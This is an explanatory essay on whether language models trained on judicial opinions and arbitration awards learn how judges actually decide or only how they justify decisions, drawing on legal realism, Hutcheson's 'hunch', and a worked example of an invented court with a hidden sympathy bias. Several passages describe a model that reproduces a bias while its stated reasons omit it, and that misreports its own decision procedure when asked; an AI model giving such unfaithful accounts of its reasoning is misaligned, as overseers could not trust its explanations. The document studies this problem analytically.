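# What AI models learn from published justifications that may not show how decisions were made

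## Published justifications and what a model could learn from them

Published justifications are the written reasons that a court or other deciding body issues with its decisions. Judicial opinions are the best-known kind. Arbitrators, whom the parties to a dispute appoint in place of a court, write similar documents called awards. Developers now train language models on both. But judges usually write their reasons after voting, and those reasons need not describe how they reached their decision. A model trained on the reasons might therefore learn how the judges decided, the rules they cite, or only how they write.

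### How an opinion comes to be written

In November 1991 the US Supreme Court heard *Lee v. Weisman*, a case about whether clergy could lead prayers at public school graduations. Five of the nine justices voted in private conference to allow the prayers, and the chief justice assigned the majority opinion to one of them, Anthony Kennedy. On March 30, 1992, Kennedy wrote to Justice Harry Blackmun, who had voted against the prayers, that "my draft looked quite wrong" and that he had rewritten it in favor of the student who objected. He added that he wanted an opinion that all the justices on his new side could join. *Justice's Papers Reveal Surprises On Key Education Cases* (Walsh, 2004) described the memo after the Library of Congress opened Blackmun's papers. One of Blackmun's law clerks advised letting Kennedy's version become the majority opinion, but wondered "how it can be so long and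 say so little." The Court issued Kennedy's opinion on June 24, 1992, after what Education Week's *Change of Heart* (2004) calls further internal exchanges of ideas.

The published opinion contains an argument from the Constitution to the result, but leaves out the first vote and the abandoned draft. Kennedy may well have changed his mind for exactly the reasons he published, but neither the opinion nor the memo is enough to tell whether he did.

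The change of sides was a surprise, but voting first and writing later is the normal order. The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), a guide for new clerks in the federal courts, describes the usual course of an appeal. A panel of three judges hears the argument and then meets, in most courts on the same day, and in most cases reaches a tentative decision at that first meeting. The presiding judge assigns the case to one member, who later writes an opinion and submits it to the other two for approval. Often the assigned judge does not write the first draft. According to Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, clerks ghostwrite the vast majority of opinions. Re calls these opinions "ratified rationalizations", meaning texts that someone else composes and the judge endorses afterward.

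The order matters because whoever drafts the opinion already knows the outcome it must support. A rationalization here means a set of reasons composed to support a conclusion already reached, whether or not the writer realizes it. In a contested case, such reasons are usually easy to find. Stephenson (2009), in *Legal Realism for Economists*, imagines a worker who complains to her boss about unpaid overtime and loses her job. A statute forbids firms to fire workers who complain to the government. A judge who favors the firm can reason that the legislature mentioned only complaints to the government and so excluded complaints to anyone else, while a judge who favors the worker can cite the maxim that courts should read remedial statutes broadly. Both arguments are respectable, and two federal appeals courts reached opposite results on this question, one in 1993 and the other in 1999.

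After thirty years as a federal appeals judge, Richard Posner wrote in *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts* (2013) that judges "tend not to be candid about how they decide cases." But he also wrote that judges can decide most appeals by applying known law to the facts, and usually do. In those cases, the published reasons are probably the real ones. In the remaining cases, which are also the ones that shape the law, a mainstream judge "could write a respectable opinion defending either outcome," so the published reasons may not show how the judge decided.

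The vote is also not always final when the writing starts. Judges say "it won't write" when a result that seemed right in conference can't be justified on paper, and Kennedy's first draft seems to be an example. Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, concludes from such reports that deciding and justifying are only partly separate. Writing changes the rationale more often than it changes the winner, but later cases rely on the rationale.

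Judicial opinions serve several purposes, none of which requires a record of how the judges made up their minds. They guide later courts, which must normally follow precedents (earlier decisions in similar cases), and a precedent draws much of its content from the opinion that accompanies it. Opinions are also meant to persuade the losing side and the public that the court acted legitimately, and they let a higher court check the reasoning.

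The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom made this point in 1961, as Oldfather recounts. A judge might think of the right result while watching a sunset, but an opinion that accurately described this would be useless to readers, who need to know whether the result is valid under existing law. Another philosopher, Martin Golding, compared the judge to the chemist August Kekulé, whose account of thinking of benzene's ring structure while dozing by a fire has no bearing on whether the structure is correct.

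This defense works well where the law is settled enough for a reader to check the result against it. Oldfather's objection concerns cases where the law is less settled. If a higher court consistently responds to a factor it never mentions, a lower-court judge who follows every published rule may still be reversed, because she could not have learned about that factor from the opinions. A model trained on those opinions is in much the same position.

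From here on, the *decision* means who wins and what the court orders. The *actual procedure* is the set of factors that determine the decision, so that changing one of them changes how often each outcome occurs. The judges may not be aware of all of them. The *stated procedure* is the set of rules and factors that the judges say, in the published justification, determined the decision. The *justifying style* is the vocabulary, structure and tone of a justification, which a writer can use for any outcome. Posner describes the conventional style as having long recitals of fact, many citations, footnotes for side issues, and "case of first impression" instead of the ordinary English "novel case".

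### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Its behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In training, the software gives the model the start of a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that word more probable. If the model gave that word probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Training repeats this over an enormous amount of text, which lowers the average penalty.

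Anything that helps a model predict the next word can lower its penalty. In judicial opinions that includes grammar, legal vocabulary, which precedents tend to appear together and, to some extent, which facts go with which outcomes. But the penalty weights every word equally, and the outcome of an appeal may come down to a single word, "affirmed" or "reversed", in an opinion of several thousand. A model that predicts the rest of the text well but guesses at the outcome therefore has only a slightly higher penalty. Many opinions also announce the result in the first paragraph, so the model learns to predict the reasons after it has seen the result.

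Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. It works the same way as the earlier training but uses much narrower text, so the model's behavior moves toward that text. *LawGPT* (2024), for instance, describes how developers fine-tuned a Chinese legal model on instructions for legal tasks. The model then did better than LLaMA 7B, a general open model, on the main tasks.

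The American Arbitration Association has built an AI arbitrator that proposes decisions in construction disputes argued on documents alone. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, a law firm's note on the launch, says the system was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards and then fine-tuned on expert-labeled examples. Human arbitrators review each outcome and revise it if necessary before issuing an award, according to the launch statement from AAA-ICDR, the association's joint name with its international division. The association's product leaflet, *AI Arbitrator* (2025), claims that the system "reflects real arbitrator logic." Awards contain the reasons arbitrators published, but training on them does not show whether those reasons led to the decisions.

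A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The model predicts each new word from all the text so far, so the reasoning can change the answer. But the question alone may already make one answer nearly certain, in which case the model writes reasoning that leads to that answer. Researchers call stated reasons *faithful* when they match what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness is most in doubt with *answer-visible reasoning*, which is written by someone or something that was already shown the answer. Most judicial opinions fit this definition, since the drafter starts from the panel's vote.

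### Three things a model might absorb

In cases like that of the worker who lost her job, a court's opinions might always base the decision on whether the worker complained to her boss or to the government, when its judges were really responding to whether the firm seemed abusive toward its staff in general. A model trained on those opinions could learn the actual procedure, the stated procedure, or only the style of justification.

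To find out which, a tester writes a description of a case and has the model decide it many times, since a model chooses its words partly at random and may not give the same answer twice. Then the tester changes one factor, leaves everything else word for word as it was, and runs the case again. Write f for the factor and x for the rest of the case. The factor matters to the model's decisions to the extent that

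P(worker wins | f present, x) − P(worker wins | f absent, x)

differs from zero.

One edit has the worker complain to the government instead of her boss. If the model learned the stated procedure, it will now rule for her much more often. Another edit keeps the complaint to her boss and adds evidence that the firm mistreats its other employees. If the model learned the actual procedure, this second edit will raise her chances, while changing who receives the complaint will make little difference. A model that learned only the justifying style won't respond reliably to either edit. Its decisions may follow whichever outcome was more common in the training text, or whichever party the description names first, and it will write a polished opinion whatever it decides.

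Real results will be messier, because judges probably respond to the law and to other things at once, and a model may do the same. The size of each shift therefore matters more than whether one occurs. The decision and the text also need separate checks. A model that copied this court perfectly would decide by the firm's conduct and then write about where the complaint went. Its opinion could match, word for word, the opinion of a model that actually applied the stated rule. To tell the two models apart, a tester would have to change the firm's conduct and see whether each model's decision changes.

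The tester also has to know what influences the judges' decisions in order to have something to compare the model with. Learning this requires the same kind of experiment on people. Researchers who gave sitting federal judges altered versions of one appeal found a gap between the judges' decisions and their written reasons.

The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s would have given a model a fair chance of learning from judicial opinions how judges actually decide. One of them, a judge, said he decided by hunch. But according to Stephenson, most of them thought that judges respond to facts in regular ways, and that a scholar could work out the real rules by matching the facts of decided cases to their outcomes and paying little attention to the official rationale. A model that predicts outcomes from facts does something similar. It can succeed only if the text includes the facts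 that influenced the judges, or others that reliably accompany them.

### Which of them is worth learning

How much a model needs to learn about a court's actual decision procedure depends on what the model is used for. A lawyer advising a client on whether to appeal needs a model that has learned the procedure, because the lawyer wants to know what the court will do, while a court that wants help with drafting can make do with much less. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) reports that in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, judges make an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning for that decision, and the judges revise it. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports, from the court's own figures, that the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and that dozens more Chinese cities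 are to get the system. By design, the language model is given the decision before it writes the reasons, so a later model trained on them would be learning partly from an earlier model's guesses at what might support the result.

Few American federal judges use AI to draft rulings or make decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 judges and received 112 replies. According to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 1.8% of the judges who replied used AI to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents, and the same share used it to "make decisions".

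If the goal is a model that judges well, learning only the style of justification is the worst outcome, because a fluent opinion can lead readers to trust a decision without good reason. Re expects that AI will be able to write opinions supporting virtually any conclusion in a contested case. The stated procedure is better for a model to learn because it is public, people can plan around it, and a losing party can point to the step that went wrong. However, it cannot settle cases where the rules support both sides.

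The way a judge actually reaches a decision does settle the case, though not always by means anyone would want to copy. Posner observes that a judge may be sympathetic to animals, the police, paramedics or asylum seekers, and may have various dislikes too. Oldfather includes a party's race or economic status among the improper factors that a court might never put in writing. A model that learned both these preferences and the court's way of writing would repeat the bias and leave it out of its stated reasons.

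However, some of the reasoning judges leave unstated is sensible. Posner describes a prisoner who missed a sixty-day deadline for filing a grievance with the prison because he had a stroke. The rules allowed late filing for "good cause", but the state would not concede that physical incapacity counted. Almost any layperson would see that a remedy is not "available" to someone too ill to ask for it, and Posner thinks judges should give that intuition real weight. He thinks most federal judges now combine rule-following with this kind of practical judgment, but often write as if they were only applying rules. A model that strictly followed the stated procedure would lose that judgment as well as the judges' unstated prejudice.

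## A worked example: an invented court whose opinions omit its real reason

We know exactly how an invented court decides cases, so we can use simple arithmetic to show what different learners could get from its records.

Suppose this court hears 1,000 criminal appeals. In each one the judges either affirm, which leaves the conviction standing, or reverse. Half of the defendants are sympathetic because, say, they have a sick child or a long record of public service. Precedent favors affirming in half of the cases with sympathetic defendants and half of the others, so each of the four combinations comes up 250 times. The judges affirm 75% of the time when the defendant is unsympathetic and 30% of the time when the defendant is sympathetic. Precedent doesn't affect their decisions, but their opinions discuss only precedent. They cite it when it supports the result and otherwise explain why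 the earlier case was different.

The 45-point gap is made up, but real judges have shown the same weakness. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, describe an experiment with a simulated appeal in which sympathy for the defendant influenced 31 US federal judges. (This is Eric Posner, not the judge Richard Posner.)

### Four ways of learning from the court

The court affirms 375 of the 500 convictions of unsympathetic defendants and 150 of the other 500, or 525 in all. Four learners have studied many of its earlier cases, and each now makes a single best guess about every one of these 1,000.

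| What the learner goes by | Its best guess | How often it matches the court |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that include sympathy | Affirm if unsympathetic, reverse if sympathetic | 72.5% |
| Facts that leave sympathy out | Always affirm | 52.5% |
| Precedent, as the opinions recommend | Whatever precedent favors | 50% |
| The finished reasons | Whatever the reasons support | Nearly 100% |

If the facts include sympathy, a learner correctly predicts the outcomes for 375 unsympathetic defendants and 350 sympathetic ones. Nobody working from the facts could do better, because the court sometimes decides cases with the same facts differently. If the facts omit sympathy, the best policy is always to guess the more common outcome. Following precedent is right in 52.5% of the cases where precedent favors affirming and 47.5% of the cases where it favors reversing, for an average of 50%. A learner given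 the finished reasons hardly has to guess, since an opinion arguing that precedent requires a new trial will end in a reversal.

The scores are a poor guide to which learner would make a good judge. The learner that follows precedent scores lowest, yet it is the only one applying the law that the court says it applies. The learner with the top score may have learned nothing about how the court decides, only how to predict an argument's conclusion from reading it.

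Language models usually sample their answers, however, instead of always giving the most likely one. A model that affirmed exactly as often as the court does, 75% of the time for unsympathetic defendants and 30% for sympathetic ones, would agree with the court in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the unsympathetic cases and 0.30² + 0.70² = 58% of the sympathetic ones, or about 60% on average. The court would agree with itself at the same rate if it heard the same appeals again, so a model that matches only 60% of the decisions could have learned the court's rates exactly.

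### Three probabilities

The learners are estimating different quantities, and it helps to write them down. The vertical bar means "given".

P(decision | facts) is the chance of each outcome for a case with these facts, which is what a lawyer advising a client wants to know. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tests this by having a model predict a US Supreme Court justice's answer to a yes-or-no legal question from the facts alone, with instructions not to use anything from the actual opinion.

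P(reasons | facts) is the probability that the court will write a particular set of reasons for a case with given facts. A model that drafts an opinion from the case file samples from its estimate of this distribution.

P(decision | facts, reasons) is the probability of each outcome given the facts of the case and the court's written reasons. In the invented court, it is close to 0 or 1 in every case and no longer depends on sympathy. Someone who has read the reasons can't predict the outcome any better by learning that the defendant has a sick child.

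The probability of a whole document, reasons and decision together, is the product of the last two:

P(reasons, decision | facts) = P(reasons | facts) × P(decision | facts, reasons).

A model that imitates the court's documents perfectly writes an argument for reversal 70% of the time when the defendant is sympathetic and 25% of the time when the defendant is unsympathetic. Every argument is about precedent, and every decision follows from the argument before it. The bias is entirely in P(reasons | facts), how often the model writes each kind of argument given the facts, so a reader who checks one opinion at a time will never find it. The model reproduces both the bias and the opinions that don't mention it because both were in the documents.

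The model would also pass a common-sense test of whether its reasoning matters. If someone replaced its argument for affirming with one for reversing, its decision would change. Its reasons do control the decision, but sympathy influenced which reasons it gave. That influence would show only if someone changed the defendant, which would shift the share of affirmances by 45 percentage points.

### How little the bias is worth in training

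A perfect imitator is an idealization. In real training, noticing sympathy lowers the penalty by very little.

With logarithms to base 2, the penalty −log p comes out in bits. A learner that knows only how often the court affirms, and predicts accordingly, pays an average penalty for each decision equal to the entropy of the outcome. For an outcome with probability p this is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

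The invented court affirms 52.5% of the time, so a learner that predicts its rulings from that rate alone has an average loss of H(0.525) = 0.998 bits, almost as much as for a fair coin. If the learner also uses sympathy, its average loss is H(0.75) = 0.811 bits for unsympathetic defendants and H(0.30) = 0.881 bits for sympathetic ones, or 0.846 bits overall. Using sympathy therefore reduces the loss by about 0.15 bits per opinion.

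The model has to predict the rest of the opinion too. If an opinion has 4,000 words and the model's loss is 2 bits per word, the total loss is 8,000 bits, and taking sympathy into account reduces it by about one part in 50,000.

Both figures are assumptions, but reasonable ones. A SCOTUSblog analysis of the length of Supreme Court opinions cites one of 2,744 words and another of 11,526. The number of bits per word can be estimated from *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large collection of training text and measured how well GPT-3 predicted a set of court opinions. The largest version needed 0.60 bits per byte, or about 3.6 bits for six characters, roughly a word and its space. Newer models should do better. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran several small recent models on web text and concluded that once a model has seen thousands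 of characters of context, the remaining uncertainty is "just a handful of bits per word." So 2 bits is probably low, and a higher figure would make the bias an even smaller part of the total.

Scheibner and colleagues also trained their own model and tracked its learning over time. Early in training, its predictions from short stretches of text were already nearly as good as they would get, while its use of distant context improved much more slowly. A link between a sick child in the statement of facts and a reversal several thousand words later is the slower kind of pattern to learn.

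Still, one part in 50,000 makes the problem look worse than it is. Most of the 8,000 bits come from the many ways to phrase a sentence. No learner could remove that uncertainty, and it doesn't push the model's parameters in any consistent direction. The training signal tends to come from a few words. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that, in models already fine-tuned on long chains of thought, a small share of tokens with high penalties supplied most of the remaining training signal. In an opinion that announces its result early, "affirmed" or "reversed" might well be among those tokens.

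The evidence also accumulates across opinions. With 1,000 of them, a statistician who had a column marked "sympathetic" would easily find the gap between 75% and 30%, which is about sixteen times its standard error. A language model has no such column, so it has to pick out sympathy from everything else in the facts, with a small reward for doing so, and it may or may not succeed.

### When a learner can recover the hidden factor

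The case file has to record the factor or something correlated with it. Suppose the court's files never describe the defendant's circumstances but do note whether family members came to the hearing, and that their attendance matches sympathy in 80% of cases. The court affirms 39% of the time when family members came and 66% of the time when they didn't. A learner that uses this clue matches the court in 63.5% of cases. Its improvement is a little more than half of what full information would give.

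A real court's files contained a factor that few people would have thought to look for. US judges who decide whether to jail a defendant before trial are legally supposed to base the decision on the risk the defendant poses. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained an algorithm to predict these decisions and found that the pixels of the mug shot alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation. The quarter of defendants whose faces the algorithm rated most likely to lead to jail were jailed at a rate 20.4 percentage points higher than the quarter it rated least likely, while the difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. Age, gender, race and skin color did not explain the result. Volunteers who compared altered photographs noticed that being well groomed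 and having a heavy face went with release. Ludwig and Mullainathan don't claim to have shown that these features cause the decisions, but an algorithm could not have found them in files without photographs.

Researchers who train machines to copy experts have studied this problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) allows for information that the expert saw and the imitator cannot see, for instance because nobody recorded it. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) give a necessary and sufficient criterion for when a learner can imitate such an expert, given the expert's recorded behavior and a diagram of what influences what. Published opinions add a further complication, because the court often writes the statement of facts itself and may shape it to fit the outcome.

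The factor also has to vary independently of the factors in the stated procedure. If precedent favored reversal for every sympathetic defendant and affirmance for everyone else, a learner that followed precedent would score 72.5%, the opinions would look honest, and no number of cases would show which one the judges were following. A few exceptions would help only a little. If sympathy and precedent favored the same outcome in 900 of the 1,000 appeals, a learner that followed precedent would still match the court 68% of the time, only 4.5 points below one that followed sympathy. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) makes a similar point about consumer choices: models reproduced some patterns in how people choose but did not respond to the features of the options as people do, so matching people's choices does not by itself show that a model chooses the way people do.

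Finally, the outcome has to carry enough weight in training. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied this problem in mathematics and question-answering tasks, where a short answer follows a long chain of thought. They added a second stage of training in which only the answer counted. Across five models, a score combining accuracy and correct format rose by about 5% on average. Training on the answers alone, without the ordinary first stage, damaged the format. On one set of arithmetic problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way followed the required layout 59% of the time, compared with almost 100% under standard training. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that label text as safe or unsafe, giving the final label its own term in the training penalty so that the reasoning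 doesn't outweigh it.

This method would need a change to work on the invented court. In the second stage, Shi and colleagues left the reasoning in the model's input and only stopped counting it toward the penalty. A judicial opinion's reasons make the decision nearly certain, so the model would be trained to predict P(decision | facts, reasons) and would learn nothing about sympathy. To teach the model how the court actually decides, a developer would have to remove the reasons and train on the facts followed directly by the decision. The whole penalty would then be about 1 bit per case, and taking sympathy into account would reduce it by 15% instead of one part in 50,000.

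A similar experiment has worked. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each choosing between two options of the same kind, such as two condos or two refrigerators. Each character's choices depended on five attributes, with weights drawn at random between −100 and 100, and the training text never mentioned the weights. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 50 choices per character, the weights implied by its new choices correlated at 0.84 with the hidden ones. The conditions were about as favorable as possible, though. Every example listed the attributes, and the model was trained to produce only the choice, with no opinion giving a different reason for it.

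### Dissents, votes and commentary

Legal training text usually includes more than majority opinions. In a dissent, a judge who heard the same case explains why the majority got it wrong. One judge on the invented court might write that her colleagues would never have read the precedent this way for a less appealing defendant. That would add sympathy to the training text as a reason for decisions, perhaps for the first time. But she wrote after the vote and wants to win the argument, so her account of the majority's motives is only evidence. The US Supreme Court produces a lot of such evidence. *October Term 2025*, a page on the data site Supreme Court Report, lists 149 opinions by the nine justices in 57 argued cases, so most were concurrences or dissents.

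Voting records can reveal regularities that no judge has written down. *DRAssist* (2025) describes a statistical model by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo that correctly predicted 83% of individual Supreme Court justices' votes without using the content of the case. It used the other eight justices' votes in the same case and all nine justices' past votes, so it couldn't forecast a vote before the ruling. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) notes that in political cases the party of the president who nominated a justice is very predictive by itself.

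What we can learn from votes depends on how we sort them. A table of the invented court's decisions by type of defendant would show the bias in two numbers, but a table by judge would not show it if all the judges shared it. Even a good predictor of votes, such as party, doesn't show which facts in a case the judges responded to.

Commentary on the court, such as a law review article, might report that it actually reverses for sympathetic defendants. A model that had read the article could repeat this finding without having worked it out from the cases. The model might also start to favor sympathetic defendants itself. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which models trained on documents about a character acted like the character when given a cue to its identity. It adds that after such training, fine-tuning a model on one of the character's behaviors can bring out another.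 By the same mechanism, a model that had read about the court's favoritism might begin to show it after fine-tuning on the court's opinions, even though the opinions never mention it.

A model may pick up a bias even from a text that criticizes it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave models scientific abstracts about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and then offered them a series of bets. Without an abstract, GPT-4o weighed losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After it read an abstract that reported a ratio of 1.96 in people and treated it as a bias, its ratio was 1.79. With the full paper, it was 1.52. The effect on Qwen 2.5, an open Chinese model, was much smaller. The prompt also told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of the effect may have come from following that instruction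 rather than from imitation, and the papers were in the prompt, not in the training data. Still, a model that reads an exposé of a court could plausibly take it as a description of how to decide cases.

### Knowing the procedure and acting on it

Being able to describe how the court decides is different from deciding that way, and a model can have either ability without the other.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Google's Gemma 2 models play a game in which they pressed buttons with unknown payoffs to collect as much as possible. A good player tries enough buttons to find the best one. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even when it was correct, they chose the best button they had already tried in 64% of their moves. Further training with rewards for good results narrowed this gap between reasoning and action. In *Scaffolding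 the Strategist* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini made decisions in a simulated market. Under standard conditions, it described the right strategy roughly 30% of the time and never carried it out.

These are fairly small or old models, and the gap seems to depend a lot on how a model was trained. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models recognize that they need an outside tool and whether they then use it. Recognition exceeded use by 42.6 percentage points in one version of the model Qwen3, but by only 2 points in the version trained to reason before answering.

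A model can also learn to make decisions in a certain way without being able to report accurately how it makes them. When Plunkett and colleagues asked their fine-tuned GPT-4o how heavily it weighed each attribute, its answers correlated at only 0.54 with the weights it was actually using. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74. The experimenters could provide those examples because they had chosen the weights themselves. Nobody has a list of the weights a real court uses, and the available reports of its reasons are its opinions. If a model learned from the invented court's records to favor sympathetic defendants and was then asked how it decides, it would probably talk about precedent.

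## Judge Hutcheson's hunch and the realist critique of judicial opinions

Joseph Hutcheson, the judge who said he decided by hunch, was a federal trial judge in Texas in 1929. By then he had spent eighteen years as a lawyer and eleven on the bench, and he later joined the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. People who knew him called him a "martinet" and "an old-time southern hot-head", according to *The Judge Intuitive* (1998), an article on his life and judicial philosophy.

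Hutcheson described his method in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929). He decided plain cases more or less on the spot, by rule of thumb. When a case was close on the law or the facts, he read everything the parties had filed, thought it over, and then waited for "that intuitive flash of understanding". He compared himself to Judge Bridlegoose, a character in Rabelais who studies all the papers in a lawsuit and then rolls dice. Hutcheson wrote that he differed only in waiting for a hunch where Bridlegoose would have used the small dice reserved for difficult cases.

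Hutcheson separated the decision from the "apologia" for it, the opinion in which the judge explains or excuses the result. Once he knew the result, he searched the available legal categories for one that would support it. His choice was limited, because a judge "cannot appear to be" arbitrary and so needs a category that at least seems to fit. Sometimes a judge almost has to invent one, but he can never quite do so, because any new category has to connect with the existing ones.

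One of Hutcheson's examples was a patent case in which the lawyers disagreed about whether a device was a real invention or only a mechanical improvement. He told them he would wait for his mind to "hunch it out." The hunch favored the patent, and he wrote an opinion full of legal argument to support it. Both lawyers were satisfied, the one who believed in hunches by the result and the other by the argument. A model trained on that opinion would have only the argument to learn from.

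Hutcheson's hunches came from working through the evidence, not from whim. In ship collision cases, where each crew swears to its own version, he replayed the collision repeatedly in his mind until some arrangement of the ships fitted the testimony. Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, treats such intuition as a skill, and people can exercise a skill very consistently without being able to say how it works. Hutcheson thought judges often couldn't explain their own intuitions. After the decision, he wrote, the way to it "becomes wholly lost to view", and he knew judges with excellent judgment whose decisions were "hardly ever affirmed for the reasons which they gave." So even a judge who sincerely tried to write down how she reached her decision might get it wrong.

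If judges lose sight of how they reached a result, Hutcheson's memory that a hunch came first is also open to doubt. He was one judge describing his own mind, and he had no count of how often any of this happened. The other realists had an argument that doesn't rely on introspection.

### From conflicting rules to a hidden cause

*Legal Realism and Legal Reality* (Etchemendy, 2021) separates the beliefs that the realists were attacking. Joseph Beale, a Harvard law professor, represents the belief that the law has an answer for every case. Christopher Langdell, the dean who had hired a generation of Harvard's law teachers, represents the belief that lawyers can work out those answers from legal materials alone. Judges still say that they follow the law and do not make it, a version of these beliefs that *Silicon Formalism* (2026) calls the "official story".

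The realist argument begins with the claim that legal materials often support more than one outcome. Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom the realists treated as their forerunner, wrote in 1897 that "you can give any conclusion a logical form." In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakery workers to sixty hours a week, holding that it interfered with freedom of contract. Holmes, by then a justice, dissented, writing that "general propositions do not decide concrete cases," a line that Hutcheson later quoted. Someone can believe in freedom of contract and still not know whether a sixty-hour limit violates it.

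In 1950 Karl Llewellyn, a law professor and the best-known legal realist, published a list of 28 pairs of opposing maxims for reading statutes. Courts had used both maxims in each pair. For example, one maxim says that a statute cannot go beyond its text, while its opposite allows a court to go beyond the text to carry out the statute's purpose. Llewellyn found that judges have a similar choice when they use precedent. A judge who dislikes an earlier decision can confine it to its exact facts, while a judge who likes it can apply any broad statement in the opinion, and lawyers accept both methods as correct.

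The second step is that materials which would have supported either result cannot explain why the judge chose one over the other. The third is that something else must explain the choice. Holmes thought it was usually an unspoken judgment about policy. Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, emphasized the judge's personality, and Llewellyn emphasized the type of situation the facts presented.

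The second step is the weakest. Suppose one judge rules for the fired worker because of the statute's purpose and another rules against her because of its wording. Each may be sincere, and each might have ruled the other way if the purpose or the wording had been different. If so, the law influenced both decisions, even though a respectable argument existed for the opposite result. A realist can fairly answer that something other than the statute made one judge care more about purpose and the other more about wording. The argument therefore shows that where the legal materials conflict, the opinion leaves out at least one cause of the decision, but not that the missing cause is the main one.

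It also reveals little about cases where the materials agree. Hutcheson decided those by rule of thumb, and Richard Posner thinks most federal appeals are of that kind.

### Whether rules do any work

In its strong form, realism holds that rules do no work at all: judges decide on other grounds and add the rules afterward. Schauer (2008) describes sophisticated lawyers who side with the realists in thinking that the citation of legal authorities is "scarcely more than a decoration." Among the leading realists, Frank came closest to this position. He wrote the conventional theory as a formula,

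R × F = D,

in which the rules and the facts together produce the decision. He proposed to replace it with

S × P = D,

where S stands for the stimuli that affect the judge and P for the judge's personality. Neither formula involves any real multiplication, but they make the disagreement clear.

Even Frank conceded that some rules of property and commercial law are fairly clear-cut. He had deeper doubts about how courts determine facts. When witnesses contradict each other, the facts of a case are whatever the judge or jury believes, and an appeals court that never saw the witnesses can do little to check. A trial judge who wants the plaintiff to win can believe the plaintiff's witnesses and then apply the rule correctly. Nobody who compares the rule with the facts in the opinion will find a mistake, because the judge's preference influenced which facts the judge found.

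H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, answered the strong form of the realist critique in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Some realists had followed Holmes in treating law as a prediction of what courts will do. That may suit a lawyer advising a client, but predicting her own decision does little to help a judge decide a case. She treats the rule as a standard that she and other officials ought to follow, and she criticizes those who depart from it. Hart called this the internal point of view.

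Hart also had an answer to the hunch. Drivers follow the traffic code when they brake at a red light, even though they don't recite it first. Similarly, a judge can reach a result by intuition and still be guided by a rule she was already disposed to observe. Hutcheson had worked with legal rules for 29 years and had just read all the briefs when his hunches came. Whether the rules shaped those hunches depends on whether different rules would have led him to different ones, which is the same test that the first section proposed for a model. Hart accepted that every rule has a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge, where judges have to choose. But he thought the core was large. That is a claim about how judges behave, and reading more opinions can't confirm it, because a judge who followed the rule and a judge who added it after deciding would write the same thing.

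Some experimental evidence suggests that legal standards affect decisions. Katz (2025) gave legal problems to 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners and told them how to interpret the law. Sympathy for one of the parties swayed them less when they were told to rely on the plain meaning of the text than when they were told to consider the legislature's intention or public policy. Law can also be the unstated influence on a decision. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that precedent influenced Chinese judges, who are not allowed to cite it as the basis of a judgment and rarely mentioned it.

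Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, had a different reply, which works even when the reasons had no influence on the decision they accompany. In his 1995 article *Giving Reasons*, he pointed out that a reason is nearly always more general than the result it supports. A court could announce only that the fired worker loses. If it adds that she loses because she complained to her boss and not to the government, that reason also applies to every other worker who does the same, including some whom the same judges would like to protect. Schauer argued that giving a reason commits judges to deciding those later cases the same way, unless they can offer a good explanation for not doing so.

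A reason added only to justify one decision can therefore become a cause of later decisions. How often this happens depends on how seriously judges take the commitment. They can escape it by finding a difference between the cases, as the judges of the invented court always did, and according to Llewellyn they have many accepted ways to do this.

### Patterns in the facts

Moderate realism holds that rules have some influence, but that judges respond mainly to the facts, and in regular ways. Herman Oliphant, another realist, gave an example in 1928. Courts had long disagreed about whether to enforce promises not to compete, and the reasons in their opinions did not account for the disagreement. Oliphant sorted the cases by who had made the promise. Courts refused to enforce it when an employee had promised not to compete with an employer after leaving the job, but enforced it when someone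 had sold a business and promised not to compete with the buyer. Both results made sense in the economic conditions of the time, although the judges had not explained them that way.

A scholar could have predicted those decisions from the facts and outcomes alone, but would have found them contradictory if given only the stated rules. Llewellyn later used "situation sense" for a judge's feel for the type of problem in front of her and how to handle it sensibly. If many judges share this sense, decisions across a whole court will follow a pattern, whereas on Frank's view there may be no pattern beyond the individual judge.

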